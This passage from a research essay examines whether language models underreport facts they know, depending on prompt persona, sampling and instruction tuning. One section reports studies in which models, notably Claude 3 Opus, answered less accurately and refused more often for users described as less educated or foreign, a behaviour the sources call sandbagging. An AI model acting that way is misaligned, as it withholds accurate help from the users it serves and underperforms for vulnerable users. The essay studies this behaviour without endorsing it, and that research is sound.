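After the careless prompt, the model answers correctly 27 points more often than the people it is imitating, so some of its own knowledge leaks into its answers. It still scores 24 points lower than after the careful prompt, so it also underreports what it knows. Finding both effects requires comparing the model with people and comparing the two prompts. Leakage makes the drop between prompts smaller, but finding leakage doesn't show that the drop is zero.

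The balance probably varies from fact to fact. When many people share the same mistake, as with the cause of the seasons, the model has read plenty of text by uninformed authors and can predict what they would write. But hardly anybody has a false belief about the area of the lake Vygozero. People who don't know a lake's area seldom write about it, and those who do might guess wildly or write "no idea". A model that has seen the figure several times may therefore state it whatever the style of the prompt. If the model does underreport here, it is more likely to give a vague answer than a specific false one.

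### Tuned models and less educated users

Tuned models can also give worse answers when the prompt suggests that someone has little education, but that person is usually the user rather than the author of the answer. Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2023) reported that models endorsed more misconceptions for users whose biographies described them as very uneducated, and called this sandbagging.

Later results are mixed. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024) tested the idea with other models and tasks and found no significant difference in accuracy between prompts that described the user as "very educated" and "very uneducated". Accuracy fell by an average of 1% with either description, compared with no description.

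Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, found large effects in some models. They put short biographies before multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA and from SciQ, a set of science exam questions. In one test, the biographies in each pair had very similar language and identical hobbies, so they differed almost only in education. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus answered these shares of the questions correctly.

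| User described in the prompt | TruthfulQA | SciQ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 95.6% |
| American, highly educated | 76.5% | 94.1% |
| American, less educated | 74.1% | 91.7% |
| Iranian, highly educated | 77.4% | 94.8% |
| Iranian, less educated | 66.2% | 69.3% |

For the Iranian users, less education lowered the score on SciQ by 25.5 points. GPT-4 showed no significant difference, and Llama 3 8B did much worse on SciQ with any of the four biographies, whatever the user's education. Some of Claude's losses came from refusals, which counted against its accuracy. Averaged over both question sets, it refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users and 3.6% when the prompt had no biography. Some refusals cited the risk of misleading the user with a guess, although Claude answered the same question correctly for someone else.

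Training on human ratings could make a model underreport what it knows even if it doesn't imitate ignorant authors. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that raters who know little about a subject prefer answers that confirm what they already believe, so a model may learn to give such users less accurate answers. It may also learn to withhold information from people it might mislead. A base model has had no such training, but it could still learn from ordinary text to simplify answers for certain readers. We can't tell from results for tuned models how often this happens.

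### A direct test on a base model

None of these experiments tested whether an untuned model's factual answers change when only the author's spelling, register or stated education changes. The work on Codex comes closest, both in how the model was trained and in comparing good and bad examples, but the task was programming. A direct test could use any recent base model with open weights and about 1,000 questions, half with a popular wrong answer and half without.

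The experimenter should use questions that the model can answer, but the way they are selected can bias the comparison. Suppose the model answers every question correctly 60% of the time under both the careful and the careless prompt. If the experimenter keeps only the questions that the model answered correctly once under the careful prompt and reuses those answers, the careful prompt scores 100% and the careless one 60%. This would look like severe underreporting when there is none. The experimenter can avoid this bias by identifying the known facts with a third prompt, then drawing new samples for the comparison.

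Each question would appear after several short introductions of similar length and content, all ending in the same unfinished sentence. These invented samples show the main variations for the question about seasons.

| Change | Sample introduction |
|---|---|
| None | I wrote these notes about the Earth after school today. |
| Spelling | I wrote thees notes about the Earth after scool today. |
| Register | did these notes about the Earth after school today lol |
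| Stated education | I wrote these notes about the Earth after failing science today. |
| Damaged text | I wr0te these n otes about the Earth after sch ool today. |

The last introduction imitates a faulty scan, which makes the text look odd without suggesting that the author is ignorant. It would therefore show how much unusual text alone lowers accuracy. Another version could attribute the careless introduction to someone asking a question and the unfinished sentence to a specialist answering it. If accuracy recovers, the model is distinguishing the specialist from the questioner.

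For each introduction, the experimenter would draw perhaps 50 samples per question and sort them into right answers, popular mistakes, other wrong answers, statements of ignorance and text that doesn't address the question. Comparing the most frequent answers across 1,000 questions would reveal fairly small effects. If changing the introduction affected whether the most frequent answer was right on one question in ten, the standard error of the difference in accuracy would be about 1 percentage point, so a 3-point drop would be unlikely to occur by chance.

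If a less-informed author makes the model underreport, right answers should give way to popular mistakes or statements of ignorance, and the popular mistakes should increase most on questions that have a common wrong answer. If the damaged text lowers accuracy as much as the careless writing does, the model is probably reacting to the odd tokens. If samples often wander off the subject, the introduction has made the task less clear. If accuracy stays the same after every introduction, the model either ignores these signs of ignorance or can't keep its knowledge out of its answers. Having the model continue each introduction with a description of the introduction's author would help distinguish these two explanations.

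## How much accuracy comes from wording, repeated sampling and the choice of weights

A base model can recall facts well without an author persona. Khalil and Mourad's prompts never describe a writer, yet the base model in their system gave the right area for 82 of 100 places. Their study helps show how much accuracy depends on prompt wording, repeated sampling and whether the weights are tuned, but they often change several of these at once, so the results don't fully support some of their claims.

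### How the system works

Khalil and Mourad built the system for the shared task of AKBC (2026), a workshop on building knowledge bases automatically. Each row of the test gives a subject and a relation, and the system has to return every correct answer. If the relation is bordering countries, the answer is Haiti for the Dominican Republic and the empty set for Mauritius, which is an island. Entrants could use models with up to 32 billion parameters in total, but could not train them further or look anything up.

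The scorer compares the predicted set $S$ with the reference set $G$. If $T$ is the number of matches, the score for the row is

$$F_1 = \frac{2T}{|S| + |G|}$$

If a prize has had five winners and a system names three people, two of them correctly, the system scores 4/8, or 0.5. If no answer exists, the empty set scores 1 and anything else scores 0. If an answer exists, the empty set scores 0. Areas and capacities count as correct if they are within 5% of the true figure.

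The table shows the unfinished line that ends each few-shot prompt, with X as the subject.

| Relation | Unfinished line | Examples | Samples per row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | The total area of X is | 5 | 64 |
| Venue capacity | The seating capacity of X is | 5 | 64 |
| Land borders | Countries sharing a land border with X: | 12 | 128 |
| Stock exchanges | X stock exchange listings: | 12 | 256 |
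| Place of death | City where X died (or none if alive as of 1 July 2026): | 12 | 128 |
| Award winners | Recipients of X: | 4 | 64 |

The examples for capacities and areas cover the whole range of the training data. For relations that may have no answer, about a third of the examples end in "none".

When the answer is a number, the program finds the sample that has the most other samples within 5% of it and answers with the median of that group. Suppose ten samples for a lake's area are 310, 480, 495, 500, 505, 510, 530, 700, 720 and 1,200 square kilometres. Six samples fall within 5% of 505 (479.75 to 530.25), more than for any other sample, and their median is 502.5. If the true area is 515, this counts as correct, while the average of all ten samples, 595, does not. Counting exact matches would not have worked, because no figure occurs twice.

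For names, the program keeps an answer if it appears in a large enough share of the samples. Khalil and Mourad chose the threshold for each relation using the training data. For example, a place of death has to appear in at least 40% of the 128 samples. If no answer reaches the threshold, the program returns the empty set.

Awards need an extra step because some have hundreds of winners, and a real winner may turn up in only a few samples. For each rare candidate, the program prompts the model with a question such as "Did Marie Curie get the Turing Award?" The prompt begins with ten solved examples, half answered "yes" and half "no". The program samples eight replies and adds the candidate if at least six are "yes" and the name appeared in at least two of the 64 original samples. This raised the score on awards by 0.027, but the test contained only ten awards.

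In every setting Gekhman and colleagues tried, asking a model whether an answer was true ranked answers better than the probability of generating them did. But this kind of check doesn't work for every kind of fact. Khalil and Mourad used a similar one in a separate system for tuned models. It ranked a true candidate above a false one 93% of the time for awards but only 45% of the time for land borders, which is worse than guessing.

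### Deciding when to answer "none"

Nearly 20% of the test rows have no answer, so a program that always returned the empty set would score almost 0.20. The organisers' baseline scored 0.296, and Khalil and Mourad's final score was 0.684. The baseline never returns the empty set, so part of their lead comes from doing so.

In the earlier tests with GPT-3, abstention depended on the model's output alone and was unreliable. Here the model can still write "none", but the program also checks how well the samples agree. The samples can consistently name a city for somebody who is still alive, so the system first samples 16 completions of a sentence stating whether the person is alive or dead on 1 July 2026, and returns the empty set if all 16 are "alive". Far more texts show whether a person is alive than mention where the person died, so a model may have learned the first but not the second.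 This check raised the score on places of death by 0.030.

The final score on places of death was still only 0.570, with a precision of 0.900 and a recall of 0.630. If the scorer gives an empty prediction full precision and an empty reference full recall, these figures imply the following results for the 100 people:

| Result | People |
|---|---|
| Correct city, or correctly "none" | 57 |
| "None" although the reference gives a city | 33 |
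| A city although the reference is empty | 6 |
| The wrong city | 4 |

About 40 of the 100 people were alive, so answering "none" every time would have scored about 0.40. The system probably named the right city for only about 23 of the other 60. Its high precision mostly reflects its caution, which gains little for people who are clearly dead, because a wrong city and a wrong "none" both score 0. The system could have used a lower threshold for these people, though we can't tell how many of the 33 missing cities the model had stored.

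### What repeated sampling added

When Khalil and Mourad increased the number of samples per row from 8 to 24, the overall score rose from 0.622 to 0.629. With 64 samples it was 0.660, but they had also changed the format of the company prompt. So only the first comparison isolates the effect of sampling, and its gain of 0.007 is small enough that it could be chance.

Drawing larger samples for three relations and adding the two extra checks then raised the score to 0.681. The checks can account for only about 0.007 of this increase, because they affected 110 of the 475 rows. That leaves about 0.014 for the extra samples and anything else that changed. Going from 64 to 128 samples did not improve results for areas and capacities.

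Comparing sampling with greedy decoding would show more clearly what sampling adds, but Khalil and Mourad don't report this comparison. Gekhman and colleagues made it with three tuned models and 1,000 samples per question.

| How the answer was chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One random sample | 13.3% |
| Greedy decoding | 21.2% |
| Most frequent answer | 22.0% |
| Sampled answer with the highest probability | 22.3% |
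| Sampled answer ranked highest by the internal classifier | 23.7% |
| A correct answer whenever one was sampled | 44.3% |

Voting beat a single random sample by 8.7 points but greedy decoding by only 0.8, so most of its benefit came from undoing the harm of sampling at a temperature of 1. Based on the last row, choosing better among the samples might double accuracy, but some of the correct samples may be lucky guesses. *Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026), a study of training models to recall facts, also found that voting over 32 samples helped tuned models only slightly.

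Another entry in the competition scored about as well as one of Khalil and Mourad's tuned models, apparently with much less sampling. *REAP* (2026) used a tuned version of the 24-billion-parameter Mistral-Small and asked it to reason about whether an answer existed. It scored 0.62 and mentions random sampling only for awards. A later version of the same model scored 0.615 in Khalil and Mourad's completion system, with 64 to 256 samples per row. A system can evidently reach such a score without many samples, but the prompts also differed, so the comparison doesn't show that the samples were useless.

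### The same prompt with different weights

Khalil and Mourad used a smaller test to choose a model. They asked each model for the areas of 100 places in several wordings, with 8 to 12 samples each. The table shows voted accuracy and the sampling ceiling for the base and tuned versions of three Gemma models from Google and Nemo from Mistral.

| Model | Base, completion | Tuned, chat | Tuned, completion | Ceiling, base | Ceiling, tuned |
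|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-27b | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| gemma-3-12b | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| gemma-2-27b | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

With completion prompts, the tuned gemma-3-27b scored 30 points below the base version, so the chat format can't explain the gap. Khalil and Mourad call this loss an "instruction tax".

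The scores are somewhat too high because Khalil and Mourad report the score of each version's best wording, which they chose using the same 100 places. The standard error of a score is at most about 5 points, so picking the best of a few wordings would usually add a few points. This could matter for the gaps of 5 to 8 points in the last two rows, but not for the gaps of about 30 points or more in the first two.

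In the full competition task, the base gemma-3-27b scored 0.684 and the tuned one 0.568, but the two models were used in different systems. The tuned model's system gave it a different hint for each sample, such as walking around a country's borders clockwise. The system then asked the model to verify each candidate, used a statistical model to estimate the probability that the candidate was right, and returned the set with the highest expected score.

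Khalil and Mourad also ran the completion system on both versions of all four models, so that only the weights differed.

| Model | Loss from using the tuned weights |
|---|---|
| gemma-3-27b | 0.085 |
| gemma-3-12b | 0.085 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.016 |
| gemma-2-27b | 0.000 |

About three quarters of the 0.116 comes from the weights, and about 0.03 from the rest of the system. If tuning changed whether the answer was right on one row in five, the standard error would be about 0.02. On that assumption, the losses of 0.085 are too large to be due to chance, but Mistral-Nemo's 0.016 could be.

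Both large losses are in Gemma 3, which suggests that they depend on how Google tuned that generation. A better base model can also lose more accuracy, but this can't fully explain the losses, because the base versions of gemma-3-12b and gemma-2-27b both scored 0.72 on areas, while their tuned versions scored 0.32 and 0.64 with completion prompts.

The loss also depends on the kind of fact. The gap between the two full systems was 0.203 on areas and 0.156 on capacities, but only 0.012 on land borders. The two numerical relations account for about two thirds of the overall gap, so a test without them would probably have shown a much smaller gap.

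Choosing a different model can matter almost as much as choosing the base version over the tuned one. In the completion system, the tuned Mistral-Small scored 0.615, and Alibaba's tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 0.551. Someone choosing a model can run the small test on areas in about one GPU-hour per version, but should also test the kinds of facts they need.

### Whether the tuned models forgot the facts

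Khalil and Mourad used only 8 to 12 samples, which is too few to support their conclusion that the drop in gemma-3-27b's ceiling means the tuned model "forgot facts it learned". If a model gives the right answer 5% of the time, ten samples will miss it 60% of the time, while 128 will almost never miss it. Tuning may therefore have made some answers rarer without removing them. It is also unclear which prompt produced the lower ceiling, because it is listed under the completion prompt in the text and under the chat interface in the table.

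Even 1,000 samples may not be enough to elicit what a model knows. Gekhman and colleagues asked Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its number with a BMW engine. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%, and never produced "Volvo Buses". Yet the classifier that read the model's internal states ranked both Volvo answers above every BMW answer. Such cases made up 9% of their questions, or 7.2% when they also required the model to give the answer a probability below 1%.

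Yang and colleagues show that further training can bring out answers that sampling missed. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards a model for correct answers and so makes them more probable. They trained three tuned models this way on factual questions and tested them on questions about other facts. On Natural Questions, Llama's accuracy rose from 30.2% to 46.4%. After training, each model correctly answered 6% to 13% of the test questions that it had missed in all 128 samples before training.

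Some of these new answers may be lucky guesses. But the training did not contain the tested facts, so the others must have been in the weights already. With 256 samples per question, the models before training came much closer to the trained ones, which also suggests that training mostly made stored answers more probable. Failing to find a correct answer in 128 samples, let alone ten, therefore doesn't prove that a model has lost the fact. These results aren't evidence about how to prompt a base model, because the "base" models in *Beyond Reasoning* were already tuned and the method changes the weights.

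In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an untuned model, Llama 3.1 8B, on medical exam questions, and its score on TriviaQA fell from 65.0% to 44.0%. The training hardly changed its accuracy on a matched set of multiple-choice TriviaQA questions. Recognising an answer is easier than producing it, but this result makes it less likely that the training erased the facts.

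They then examined 300 questions that the model had answered correctly before the training and incorrectly after it. For 77.3% of them, the trained model's answer was too long or in the wrong format for the scorer. A prompt with four solved examples recovered the right answer to 90% of the 300 questions, which removed most of the apparent forgetting in this sample.

Format probably explains less of the loss in Gemma 3, because Khalil and Mourad's program looks for a number in each sample and their full system already uses solved examples. Training on medical questions is also narrower than general instruction tuning. To test whether the tuned Gemma still stores each place's area, someone could draw many more samples, ask it to choose between several figures, or train a classifier on its internal states.

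The conversation before a question can also keep a fact out of a tuned model's answers. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) pressed models to accept false answers to questions they had answered correctly. Llama 3.2 3B then gave the right answer in 16 of 46 cases with the misleading conversation still in the prompt, and in 42 of 46 when a neutral exchange replaced it. The weights were the same in both conditions, so forgetting does not explain most of the wrong answers.

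### A benchmark on which tuned models did better

*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of five models, including gemma-3-27b. The tuned version did at least as well as the base version in every pair.

Their benchmark tests a different kind of knowledge. A typical question is whether a 16-year-old has ever used marijuana, with "yes" and "no" as lettered options. The researchers compare the probabilities the model gives to the letters with the shares of people who gave each answer in a large US survey. A model that put all the probability on either answer would do badly, because only some 16-year-olds have used marijuana.

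The format may also have favoured the tuned models. The prompts contained no solved examples, and a base model may not answer a multiple-choice question with a letter. Tuning raised the score from zero on some tasks, perhaps partly because the tuned models were better at following the format.

The scores were also all low. On the harder tasks, which ask about groups defined by several traits, such as age and income, the best tuned models averaged 17 out of 100 with questions like the one above and 33 when the researchers asked for the probability directly. On a subset of these tasks, a program given only the overall rate across all groups would have scored 46. The models showed so little knowledge that the comparison can't show whether tuning makes single facts harder to recall, but it is a reason not to assume that base models are better at every task involving knowledge.

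### Whether a prompt should avoid questions

Khalil and Mourad's rule "Never ask a question" remains untested, because they never gave the base model the same examples both as finished sentences and as questions with answers. Their own system breaks the rule when it asks whether someone won an award, and that step improved the score.

Tuned models were about equally accurate whether the prompt was a question or a text to complete. In the small test on areas, eight tuned models averaged 55% through the chat interface and 54% with completion prompts. Base models may respond differently, because they sometimes continue a bare question with more questions. But GPT-3's results showed that solved examples largely prevent this, so completion prompts may have little advantage over questions once the prompt contains five solved examples.

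None of Khalil and Mourad's comparisons isolates the effect of the question form for a base model. A test that did would prompt the base gemma-3-27b about the same five places in both forms, "The total area of Bodensee is 536 square kilometres" and "What is the total area of Bodensee? 536 square kilometres", with the same number of samples and the same rule for combining them.

The precise meaning of the words may matter more. AKBC defines a venue's capacity as the highest published figure, including standing room, but Khalil and Mourad's prompt uses the phrase "seating capacity". A model that has stored both figures for a stadium could therefore give the wrong one. The examples use the organisers' figures, but a reader can't tell from five numbers which definition they follow. The system scored only 0.316 on capacities, though the wording can't be the only reason, since *REAP* scored just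 0.23 and reports that its model often confused venues with larger ones of the same name in the same city. Comparing "seating capacity" with "maximum capacity" on the training rows would show how much the wording affects accuracy.
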